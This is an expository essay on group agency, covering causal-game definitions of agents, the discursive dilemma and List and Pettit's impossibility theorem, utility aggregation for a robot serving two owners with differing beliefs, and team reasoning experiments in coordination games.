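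Policies can also depend on one another. Suppose two friends, a woman and a man, want to spend the evening together. The opera is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, a football match is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. Her best policy depends on his and his on hers, so the arrows between their policies form a loop. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. This game has three: both go to the opera, both go to the match, or each goes to their own favourite with probability two thirds.

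Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function. Whatever the settings of the other mechanisms, it must pick a policy that the chosen standard of rationality allows. The standard is usually best response, but others can be used. Because a constant utility function would make every policy a best response, they also define a non-trivial agent, which must treat the same inputs differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

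The extra condition is fairly easy to meet. A woman who changes her route to work whenever the price of tin changes, for no reason, would meet it with a constant utility function. So we still have to check whether the utility function explains anything.

### Matching a simple model to a detailed one

To compare a detailed model with a simple one, we need a translation between them. We match each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model, using no detailed variable twice and leaving out any we don't need. We then say how to translate the variables' values, for example from three votes into one decision, and how to translate changes to the mechanisms.

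For any change to the mechanisms that the translation covers, making the change in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the change first and making it in the simple model. If there are several solutions, both routes must give the same set of them. The two models must also agree when we change nothing. If these conditions hold, the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one. In a strong abstraction, every setting of the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to something we could do in the detailed model.

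To try this on the law firm, suppose each partner votes for whatever she thinks best. As before, Cole puts the chance of winning at 40 per cent and the others at 60, and Bell feels losses twice as strongly as her partners do. A loss still costs 100,000 dollars and routine work still brings in 50,000, but the amount the firm would clear by winning now varies. Ames votes for the case if that amount is above 150,000 dollars, Bell if it is above about 217,000, and Cole if it is above 275,000.

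The case therefore gets a majority exactly when Bell is in favour. If we model the firm as a single agent that puts the chance at 60 per cent and counts losses double, we can predict its decision for any amount, even if the income from routine work changes.

Then a new witness comes forward, and all three partners raise the chance of winning to 80 per cent. Suppose a win would now bring only 100,000 dollars. Ames and Cole each value the case at 60,000, which is more than routine work would bring, and vote for it. Bell values it at 40,000 and votes against. The firm takes the case, but the single-agent model predicts that it will decline, even after we update the chance. We could make the model fit by translating the witness's arrival as a change in the firm's attitude to losses as well as in its beliefs. That seems contrived, but the definition allows it, because Jørgensen and colleagues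 put almost no limits on how we may translate changes. They think any further limits must come from the context, so applying the definition still takes some of the judgement they hoped to replace.

### The actor and the critic

Their main example is a common design in reinforcement learning that divides the work between a critic, which predicts how much reward each action would bring, and an actor, which takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In the causal game, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, and the critic loses utility in proportion to the square of its error. Neither part's utility is the reward itself.

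Suppose the actor can press a left or a right button. The left button leads to a red room 20 per cent of the time and the right button 70 per cent. Otherwise, the system ends up in a blue room. A reward follows 90 per cent of the time in the red room and 10 per cent in the blue one. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the left button and 0.66 for the right, so the actor presses the right. If we swap the reward probabilities between the rooms, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor presses the left.

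The actor responds to this change only because the predictions change. If we held them fixed, it would keep pressing the same button whatever happened in the rooms. The critic aims only to predict the reward accurately, whether the reward is high or low. Yet the pair always presses the button with the higher expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the pair. The two models agree however we change the chances of reaching each room or the rewards there.

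A standard method for reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence which room the system enters. Someone who checked the two parts separately could wrongly conclude that the system as a whole had no such aim. Kenton and colleagues had already pointed out that a coarser diagram, with one agent, gives the intuitive answer that the system does have this aim. The later proof justifies using the coarser diagram.

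The proof needs a better critic than the one described so far, which loses utility only for errors about the action that the actor takes. Suppose the critic predicts 0.26 for the left button and 0 for the right. The actor presses the left button, for which the prediction is accurate, and never tests the right one. Both parts are making best responses, but the pair is stuck with the worse button. The formal version rules this out by giving the critic an equation that makes it accurate about both buttons.

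The simple model also leaves out the critic, because the only decision it includes is the actor's. In this respect, the pair resembles one person with a very good adviser more than a committee. The model therefore can't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

It would be natural to expect agents with exactly the same goal to form a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show that they may not. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the same payoff:

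| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent who made both choices would choose 1 and 1. Two separate agents might do the same, but they might also both choose 0. Each choice would then be a best response, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The detailed model therefore fails the test, because it has two solutions while the simple model has one.

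The law firm has the same problem if the partners are strategic. Suppose all three want to take a case, but each expects the others to vote against it. No single vote can change the result, so voting against it is a best response for each partner. The firm then turns down a case that every partner wants. It avoided this in the earlier example only because of the assumption that each partner votes for what she thinks best.

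The procedure in *Discovering Agents* assigns each decision to an agent according to the utility the decision serves. When a robot and a human pursue the same utility, and only the human knows her preferences, the procedure labels all their decisions as those of one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and leave it for later work. Judging by the table, the label could be right or wrong, depending on how the robot and human choose.

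Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a different standard, which they call first mover rationality. Each agent chooses as if it were going first and the other would then make a best response. It expects 0 to be met with 0, for a payoff of 1, and 1 to be met with 1, for a payoff of 2. Both agents therefore choose 1, the worse solution disappears, and the pair counts as one agent. (Team reasoning, in which each asks what "we" should do, is another way out.)

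The new standard has its own drawbacks. Each agent assumes that the other will adapt, but neither does. If one is stuck at 0, the other still chooses 1 and both get nothing. An agent making a best response would have switched to 0 and got a payoff of 1. Ties are also a problem, because if choosing 0 together were worth 2 as well, each agent would accept either number, and they might pick different ones unless they broke ties the same way.

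The actor-critic example would also fail under first mover rationality. A critic that thought ahead would realise that the actor follows its predictions. With the original rewards, an accurate prediction has an average squared error of about 0.19 for the left button and 0.22 for the right, because the left button's reward is less uncertain. The critic would therefore do best by predicting a very low reward for the right button, so that the actor keeps pressing the left. First mover rationality unites the two agents in the table but puts the actor and critic in conflict, so we can't tell whether a group is one agent from its members' goals alone.

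### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result about when a group can't be an agent (their Proposition 16). Suppose the parts behind a group's decision have policies that stay the same whatever the other mechanisms are, and the translation preserves every difference between the inputs to that decision. Then the group's policy stays the same too, so the group is not a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction.

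A ticket machine that charges adults five euros and children three shows why the proviso matters. If our simple model records only "passengers", the average fare will fall in the school holidays, when more children travel. Because the model doesn't distinguish adults from children, the machine will look like an agent that has cut its prices to attract families, even though its prices haven't changed.

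A fixed policy can produce different outputs. A thermostat turns the heating on or off according to the temperature, but always by the same rule. Kenton and colleagues point out that if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, so by their definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to what works but the finished policy usually doesn't.

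Whether the ant colony is a non-trivial agent depends largely on what we include in the system. If every ant follows fixed rules, the proposition implies that the colony is not one when it chooses a nest, even though it picks different nests in different woods. If we include the natural selection that shaped those rules, it may be one.

The proposition also gives only limited reassurance about what a group could do, because a group that can't revise its policies may already have very good ones. AlphaGo's network, for example, has a fixed policy once its training is over, so a group of such networks would fall under the proposition, although the approach of Orseau and colleagues favours treating even one of them as an agent.

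### Five countries vote on pollution

Two models of a real group are unlikely to agree exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues use a simulation to illustrate approximate agreement. They describe it as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from her own country's pollution, at a declining rate, and suffers from the world total. If her country's pollution is q and the world's is Q, her utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where a, b and d differ between citizens. Taxes or campaigns can reduce a citizen's value of a, so that she gains less from her country's pollution.

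The detailed model has an equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens. The simple model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country with this utility does best by polluting A/(2B) − (D/B)Q, so only the ratios A/B and D/B matter.

A neural network learns how taxes on citizens change the countries' utilities. Its input is the change to every citizen's a, and its output is one value of A/B for each country. The researchers assume that taxes don't change D/B, which they estimate beforehand. They train the network on 1,000 sets of taxes and test it on 500 new ones. They compare it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without taxes.

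They try three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, with payments that make it worthwhile for everyone to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and her preferences determine the country's choice.

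| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

These are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. For scale, the five countries together would pollute about 8.3 units under the first rule if every citizen had preferences in the middle of the simulated range. The simple model's error is 95 per cent lower than the baseline's under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule and 89 per cent lower under median voting, but 9 per cent higher under the random dictator rule.

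The first result was guaranteed, apart from the small error of 0.062, which measures how well the network learned. Adding up utilities of the form aq − bq² − dQ² gives another utility of that form, so under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model assumes.

Median voting has no such guarantee, so its low error is more interesting. However, the simulation draws the citizens of all five countries from the same fairly narrow range of preferences, and the median preference of many similar people is usually close to the average. A country divided into two opposed camps of nearly equal size would be a harder case, because a small tax could shift the median from one camp to the other.

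A more serious problem with both results is that the network can assign each country a new A/B every time the taxes change. Whatever amounts the five countries pollute, some set of five ratios makes those amounts an equilibrium. If a country polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less pollution, the network could learn this pattern too, and would represent it as a growing national taste for pollution. A low error therefore shows that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a way that a network can learn, but not that the country is responding rationally to anything.

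The random dictator result is misleading in the opposite direction. Each dictator has a utility of exactly the assumed form, so once the lottery is over, every country behaves as a perfect agent, though its goals can change from one lottery to the next. The simple model has no information about who won, and the same taxes can lead to very different pollution levels under different dictators. No single forecast could be right each time, which is why the baseline also has a large error. The network probably does even worse because it has learned some of the noise in its training examples.

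A stricter version of the experiment would let each country's A/B depend only on the taxes its own citizens pay. If a country is an agent, a tax abroad may change how much it pollutes by changing the world total, but it should not change what the country wants. The present network takes the taxes on all 1,000 citizens as input, so its A/B for one country can depend on taxes in another.

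## How a group's judgments and choices depend on its members

To predict a group by treating it as one agent, we need to know what it believes and wants. Taking the majority view of its members on each question can give contradictory answers when the questions are connected, even if every member's own answers are consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a second client comes to the law firm after a delivery van hit her. The partners agree that she has a good claim against the van's owner if and only if the owner neglected the brakes (p) and bad brakes caused the accident (q). Ames believes both. Bell believes the owner neglected the brakes, but thinks the client stepped out too late for even good brakes to help. Cole believes bad brakes caused the accident, but thinks the owner had maintained them properly.

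| | Owner neglected the brakes (p) | Bad brakes caused the accident (q) | Good claim (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm follows the majority in each column, it accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". None of the partners would accept that combination as her own view. The firm's judgments are inconsistent because different majorities support p and q. Ames and Bell support p, Ames and Cole support q, and only Ames supports both.

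The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. In one of their examples, three judges must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant's behaviour breached it. The defendant is liable if they vote on those two issues separately, but not if they vote directly on liability. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise whenever people discuss connected questions together.

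*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case. Three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different condition, so a majority of two to one accepts each one, yet all three workers oppose the purchase.

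### The impossibility theorem

A group might hope to escape by replacing majority voting with some other aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any judgments the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
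- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts, among the propositions under discussion).

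The theorem covers any group of two or more people who must judge p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". The three partners' judgments show why the conditions clash. Under anonymity and systematicity, the firm's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many partners accept it. Two partners accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q", so the firm must accept all three propositions or none.

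If the firm accepts p, q and the negation of "p and q", deductive closure also commits it to "p and q", which contradicts the negation. If it accepts none of the three, completeness commits it to "p and q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "p and q" entails p, which the firm has not accepted. Universal domain prevents us from dismissing the partners' judgments as an exception.

The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding people in pairs. One person in each pair accepts both p and q and the other rejects both, so each pair adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three propositions. With an even number, the members can split equally over "p and q", and the firm must then accept either both "p and q" and its negation, or neither.

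The theorem applies only to yes-or-no judgments. If the partners reported probabilities, the firm could average them without contradicting itself, although pooling probabilities has its own difficulties. Kenneth Arrow's older and more famous theorem concerns rankings of options rather than sets of connected judgments.

### Ways out and their costs

Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt. It requires the firm to treat the client's claim as just another proposition, although the partners think of it as following from p and q. Under premise-based voting, the partners vote only on p and q, and the firm derives its verdict on the claim from the results. The firm then accepts the claim and can give the client its reasons. But it overrules two of its three partners on the question that matters most to them, and in the electrocution example it would overrule everyone.

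The partners must also agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. A partner who has seen a hundred such claims fail might be surer that this claim is bad than she is of anything about the brakes, and so conclude that p or q must be false.

Under conclusion-based voting, the partners instead vote only on the claim, and the firm declines the case. The firm can then no longer accept both p and q, and the vote doesn't settle which to drop. This becomes a problem if the firm has to do more than send a refusal, for example if another pedestrian hit by the same van comes in the following week.

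Groups usually decide connected questions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it won't borrow, it must make those cuts or break one of its promises. A group can stay consistent by using sequential priority, which means treating past decisions as binding and voting only on what they leave open.

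Its drawback is that the outcome depends on the order of the questions. If the partners accept p and then q, the firm has to accept the claim. If they reject the claim first and then accept p, the firm has to reject q. If they reject the claim and then accept q, it has to reject p. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among these three outcomes without changing any partner's mind.

The partners could instead take a trial vote, notice the contradiction, discuss it and vote again. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, reports that Pettit favours this method of letting a group revise its own verdicts. It comes closest to the commitment to rational unity that Rovane requires of an agent, and it doesn't fix in advance which propositions take priority. But someone has to change their mind, and the firm's decision depends heavily on who does and about which proposition. If Bell accepts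 q, the firm takes the case, but if she gives up p instead, it declines. A stubborn partner therefore has an advantage, and there's no guarantee that anyone will change their vote.

Relaxing the other conditions can also prevent contradictions. If Ames's judgments always counted as the firm's, the firm would be as consistent as Ames, but it would make no use of what Bell and Cole know. A milder version gives someone authority only to resolve contradictions, and those decisions can be appealed. A company's directors have roughly this role.

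Relaxing universal domain helps if the members' opinions line up. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's judgments match hers. Ames, Bell and Cole can't form such a row. Given their views on p and q, Ames would have to stand in the middle, but only she accepts "p and q", so the two partners who reject it would be on either side of her.

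A group can also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority. With k questions, it will never contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members believe. Fewer than one in k members can then disagree with any given verdict, so at least one member agrees with every verdict, and her judgments are consistent. For the three questions in the table, the threshold is more than two thirds, so all three partners would have to agree, and the firm would have no opinion on any of the questions.

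Some rules produce a compromise by selecting the consistent position that differs least from the members' judgments. These rules don't give the firm a single answer, because three positions tie at four disagreements each: accepting everything, adopting Bell's view, and adopting Cole's.

### What the members' views determine

In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit use these results and the philosophical idea of supervenience to explain how a group's judgments relate to those of its members. A group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments if the group could not judge differently unless at least one member did.

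Under premise-based voting, a firm's verdict on the claim depends on what its partners think about the other propositions, not just on what they think about the claim. A rival firm might have one partner who accepts both p and q and two who reject both. In each firm, one partner thinks the claim is good and two think it is bad. But Ames's firm accepts the claim, and its rival rejects it, because the rival has no majority for either premise. List and Pettit call this kind of supervenience "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise".

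Even all the partners' judgments together don't determine the firm's verdict. The same three partners would decline the case under conclusion-based voting, so we also need to know the firm's rule. Under sequential priority we need its history too, because two firms with the same members, opinions and rules can reach different verdicts if they took up the questions in a different order. These are also facts about people, such as which rule the partners are willing to follow and what they did last year, but they aren't judgments about the brakes.

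*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), a reply to List and Pettit, questions whether the rationality of a group's beliefs must supervene on the rationality of its members' beliefs, even setwise. It proposes that regular feedback between the group's rationality and its members' habits of behaviour is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious.

### Is the group more than its procedure?

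List and Pettit think this indirect dependence gives a group a kind of autonomy. They argue that because the firm can hold a view that most of its members reject, we can't explain what the firm does by looking only at its members. A reductionist will reply that the firm accepted the claim because three people voted on two questions and then applied a rule, and that this is a procedure, not a further agent.

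*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) develops this reply by arguing that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. Even if a group often believes what few of its members believe, and its belief about one proposition depends on their attitudes to others, we may still be able to predict the group from its members. The law firm case supports this objection, since anyone who knows the rule and the six votes on p and q can easily work out the verdict.

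Moen objects instead that the discursive dilemma arises only if the members vote sincerely, which they may have good reason not to do. Suppose that Bell and Cole mainly want to keep the firm out of the case, and that all the partners know how the others will vote. Under premise-based voting, Bell can vote against p, as if she thought the owner had looked after the brakes. Only Ames then supports p, and the firm declines the case. Cole could get the same result by voting against q.

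Now suppose that Bell and Cole care more about the firm's findings on the brakes than about the case, and that the firm uses conclusion-based voting. If the firm rejects the claim, it will have to give up p or q. Say it would give up q. Cole believes q and rejects p, so in her opinion the firm would be wrong about both. If she votes for the claim instead, she and Ames have a majority, and the firm is at least right about q. (Moen expects both Bell and Cole to vote this way, but one of them is enough.)

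Under either rule, the firm therefore declines when Bell and Cole care about the outcome and accepts when they care about the premises. Moen concludes that the members' preferences control what the group believes, and that we can understand this only by considering the members individually.

This objection is strongest for small committees whose members know one another well, such as the tenure committee in Moen's example. It is weaker where voters can't predict the other votes, or where they care about getting each answer right, as judges often do. Insincere voting doesn't make the firm inconsistent, so the firm might still pass Dennett's test, but it does make the firm's beliefs less reliable. After Bell's vote, the firm's recorded view is that the owner looked after his brakes, although two of the three partners think he didn't. An outsider who assumed that the firm believes what its evidence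 supports could be badly wrong about what it will do for the van's next victim.

Evidence about real groups also supports reductionism in some cases. *Accounting for groups* examines how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgments. It finds that each of List and Pettit's conditions can fail for reasons easily explained in terms of individuals. It concludes that group agency may take several forms, and that some groups that seem irreducible turn out to be reducible when we look closely at how they deliberate.

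These replies considerably weaken the view that we need group agents to explain such verdicts, but it can still be useful to treat the firm as one. Suppose the partners voted sincerely on the premises, and the firm now has to decide whether to pay for an expert on brakes. Someone who asks each partner whether the claim is good will expect the firm not to pay. If she instead attributes to the firm the belief that the claim is good, she'll expect it to pay, and she'll be right as long as the firm stands by its verdicts. The reductionist can predict this too, but she needs to know the votes on the premises, the rule and whether the partners will keep to it, which is much easier to find out for three partners than for an airline.

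The firm's partners bring it closer to being an agent by using the rule to keep a growing body of judgments consistent, and then acting on those judgments. The rule by itself is not an agent, just as the rule "one cuts, the other chooses" is not.

### Adding up what the members want

To act on its judgments, a group also needs to compare outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known theorem about this in the 1950s. Suppose that the group and each of its members rank options by expected utility, using the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

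A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else. Critch and Russell (2017) prove a closely related result in *Servant of Many Masters*: when two people have the same beliefs, the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

The ruler from Kosoy's test helps explain why. This time we plot each policy as a point, with its expected utility for Ames on the horizontal axis and for Bell on the vertical axis. Lotteries between policies fill in the gaps between the points, so the ruler can touch any point on the upper right edge of the resulting region without cutting into it. The ruler's slope gives the weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum of utilities.

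Suppose Ames and Bell agree that the contingency case has a 60 per cent chance of winning. As before, the case is worth 80 to Ames and 40 to Bell, and routine work is worth 50 to each. With equal weights, taking the case scores 120 and declining scores 100, so the firm takes it. Ames gains 30 over routine work and Bell loses 10, so the firm would decline only if Bell's weight were more than three times Ames's.

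The theorem doesn't tell us what the weights should be, and it can't, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary.

### When the members' beliefs differ too

The partners don't all agree on the chance of winning that case, and Bell's utilities also differ from the others'. It seems natural to average the partners' probabilities, take a weighted sum of their utilities, and have the firm use the results to maximise expected utility.

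Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that a group that combines its members' probabilities and utilities separately can't always respect their unanimous preferences unless one member dictates the result. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that a similar problem arises for any group with one set of probabilities and one utility function, whatever method it uses to arrive at them. If its members differ enough in both respects, the group can respect their unanimous preferences only by copying one of them, if at all.

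An example from Critch and Russell shows how a group can go against a preference that all its members share. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. They don't care about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

The robot could always split the cake between Alice and Bob, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each values this bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27, so they both prefer it to splitting the cake.

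Now suppose the robot averages their beliefs and adds their utilities. It gives red a probability of one half, so the bet is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, a total of 30, while sharing has a total of 40. The robot therefore shares the cake, although both owners would rather bet. A different probability would not change its choice, because one person gets the whole cake whatever the colour, so the bet's total is always 30.

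Fixed weights can't give both Alice and Bob what they expect from the bet, even if the weights are unequal. If Alice's share of the weight is above two thirds, the robot always gives her the whole cake. If it is below one third, Bob always gets it. In between, the robot always shares. At exactly two thirds, the robot is indifferent between sharing and giving Alice everything, so it could choose between those options based on the colour. But Bob would then get at most half a cake, which is worth 20 to him, less than the 27 he expects from the bet. The same applies to Alice at one third.

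### Weights that follow successful predictions

A robot can do better if its weights change with what it observes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two people with different beliefs exactly when, at every step, it maximises a sum of this form:

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(U₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability the first person assigned to the robot's observations so far, given its actions. E₁(U₁) is her expected utility from the robot's next action and later policy, according to her updated beliefs. The second person's terms are defined the same way. The robot judges what is good for each person by that person's beliefs, so it doesn't need to average their beliefs. It gives more weight to whoever predicted its observations better.

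In the cake example, suppose Alice's and Bob's weights start out equal. If the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake, as in the bet.

The shift is more gradual when the disagreement is milder. Suppose a new cake arrives every day. Alice thinks each has a 60 per cent chance of being red, Bob thinks 40 per cent, and both treat the days as independent. The utilities are the same as before and add up from day to day.

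| Cakes so far | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | What the robot does with the latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 40% | Shares it |
| Red, red | 69% | 31% | Gives it to Alice |
| Red, red, green | 60% | 40% | Shares it |

After two red cakes, the weights are in the ratio 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.4, or 9 to 4. Alice's share is then above two thirds, so she gets the second cake. Before any cakes arrive, she thinks there is a 36 per cent chance of two reds and a 48 per cent chance of one cake of each colour, so she expects the second cake to be worth 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 to her. Bob also expects 20.4, and both think this slightly better than sharing every time.

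Successful predictions increase a person's weight, whether or not they came from good judgement. Suppose each cake is equally likely to be red or green, so that Alice and Bob are equally wrong. The robot shares a cake only when the numbers of red and green cakes so far differ by at most one. By the hundredth day, the chance that it shares the cake is about 8 per cent. Otherwise, one of them gets the whole cake through luck.

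The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot should serve Alice. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and the robot should serve Bob. The best policy for this imaginary problem is Pareto-optimal for the real Alice and Bob. As observations come in, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how the coin landed, which shifts the weights. Critch notes that the coin ties facts about the world to facts about what is worth pursuing. He suggests that a person whose mind worked this way might feel she was discovering the answer to a moral question when she was only shifting weight from one set of goals to another.

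The robot escapes the impossibility results because it doesn't have one set of probabilities and one utility function over cakes. It values cake for Alice more when the cake is red, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour. Someone who tried to predict its behaviour from fixed goals would keep finding that its preferences had changed.

We might also doubt that a group should respect an agreement of this kind. Alice and Bob both like the bet, but only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". A parent who loved them equally would share the cake, whatever she believed about its colour, because a total of 40 is better than 30. Critch, however, asks what terms would persuade two parties, such as rival countries, to build one machine together instead of competing with two. Each party will judge the terms by its own beliefs, so the policy they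 both accept may be one that a parent would consider wasteful.

That argument depends on the two sides still disagreeing after they negotiate. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and no longer want to change their own. But if Alice learns that Bob is 90 per cent sure of green, she should wonder what he has seen. If he has visited the bakery, she would do better to ask him about it than to bet against him.

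Pareto optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights. A robot that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to build it. While they bargain over the weights, each has a reason to exaggerate, for instance by claiming to have a better alternative to a deal. Once Alice has received the first red cake, Bob has a reason to break the agreement, unless they have made sure that he can't reprogram the robot.

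## How separate agents come to act as one

An aggregation rule can determine what a firm has decided, but it can't make the partners act on the decision. The polyps of a man o' war act as one because they are physically attached. Honeybees do so partly by eating one another's eggs. People can do so by reasoning as a team or by committing themselves to one another.

### Reasoning as a team

In what game theorists call a Hi-Lo game, two agents with a shared payoff may get stuck on the worse of two matching choices. Suppose Ames and Bell lose each other in a strange city, with no phones and two cafés where they might meet. Each gets 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the bad one, and 0 if they miss each other. Nearly everyone thinks they should obviously go to the good café, but standard game theory can't explain why, because each has a reason to go there only if she expects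 the other to.

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) examines several attempts to break this circle. In one, Ames assumes that Bell is equally likely to go to either café. The good café is then worth 1 to Ames on average and the bad one a half, so she goes to the good one. But if that argument is sound, Bell can work it out too and will certainly go to the good café, so Ames's assumption was wrong. Caring about each other doesn't help either. Ames and Bell always get the same payoff, so any weighted average of the two payoffs equals Ames's own.

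Team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different versions, replaces the question "what should I do?" with "what should we do?" Ames looks for the best pair of choices, which is for both of them to go to the good café, and does her part. If each knows that the other reasons this way, they meet. Team reasoning would also solve the problem of the firm whose partners all wanted a case but voted against it because each expected the others to.

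The two versions lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Bacharach's team reasoner maximises the team's payoff, allowing for the chance that the other player isn't reasoning as a member of the team. If the team's payoff is the sum of the two, she cooperates even when she is certain that the other will defect, because a total of 5 is better than a total of 2, even though she gets nothing herself. Sugden's team reasoner would not cooperate in that case, because she does her part only if she has some assurance that the other player will too, and only if both of them gain.

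Some game theorists object to the whole approach. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* argues that it abandons methodological individualism, the assumption that players choose what is best by their own preferences. Strong Stackelberg reasoning, which resembles the first mover rationality of Jørgensen and colleagues, keeps this assumption and still leads Ames to choose the good café without thinking in terms of "we".

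In defence of team reasoning, Gold and Colman point out that every theory of rational choice has to start from some unit that chooses, and that standard theory assumes this unit is the individual. The unit could be smaller. Economists who study choices over time sometimes model a person as a series of momentary selves with different preferences, yet few people think that only the momentary self's aims matter. But Gold and Colman doubt that rationality in the ordinary sense, choosing good means to given ends, could require Ames to think as part of a team. Bacharach held that people see a problem this way involuntarily, if at all, and Sugden that they may choose to but needn't. So the theory explains what people do once they see themselves as a unit, but why they see themselves that way is a question for psychology or ethics.

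### Eighteen games in Trento

In experiments, almost everyone makes the better choice in a simple Hi-Lo game, but this is poor evidence for team reasoning because a much cruder player would do the same. Level-k theory assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, a level-2 player expects the other to be at level 1, and so on. In the café example, players at all these levels go to the good café.

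The theories disagree about a game with three options, in which two players each get 10 euros if both choose the first, 10 if both choose the second, 9 if both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. If nothing distinguishes the two 10-euro options, players who aim for 10 will fail to match half the time and get 5 on average. A team reasoner sees that only the third option is unique and chooses it for a sure 9. A level-1 player chooses one of the 10-euro options, as do the players at higher levels who try to match her.

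Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, had 126 students at the University of Trento play 18 games of this kind. Each game appeared on a screen as three circles of the same colour, with the payoffs for "you" and "the other" written inside. In every game, two circles had mirror-image payoffs, and the third was the best choice for a team. The researchers rotated the circles between treatments to check for any effect of position. Players changed partners between games and learned no results until the end, when they received their winnings from one game drawn at random.

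The share of players who chose the odd circle ranged from 1.6 to 96.8 per cent. Four of the games show how much this share depended on the payoffs.

| The odd circle's payoffs, compared with the others | Level-k prediction | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse for both players (8 and 7, against 10 and 9) | Under a third | 1.6% |
| Better for one player, worse for the other, and more unequal | Over a third | 19.8% |
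| Between the others' high and low payoffs, and less unequal | Under a third | 69.0% |
| Between the others' high and low payoffs, and equal | Under a third | 88.9% |

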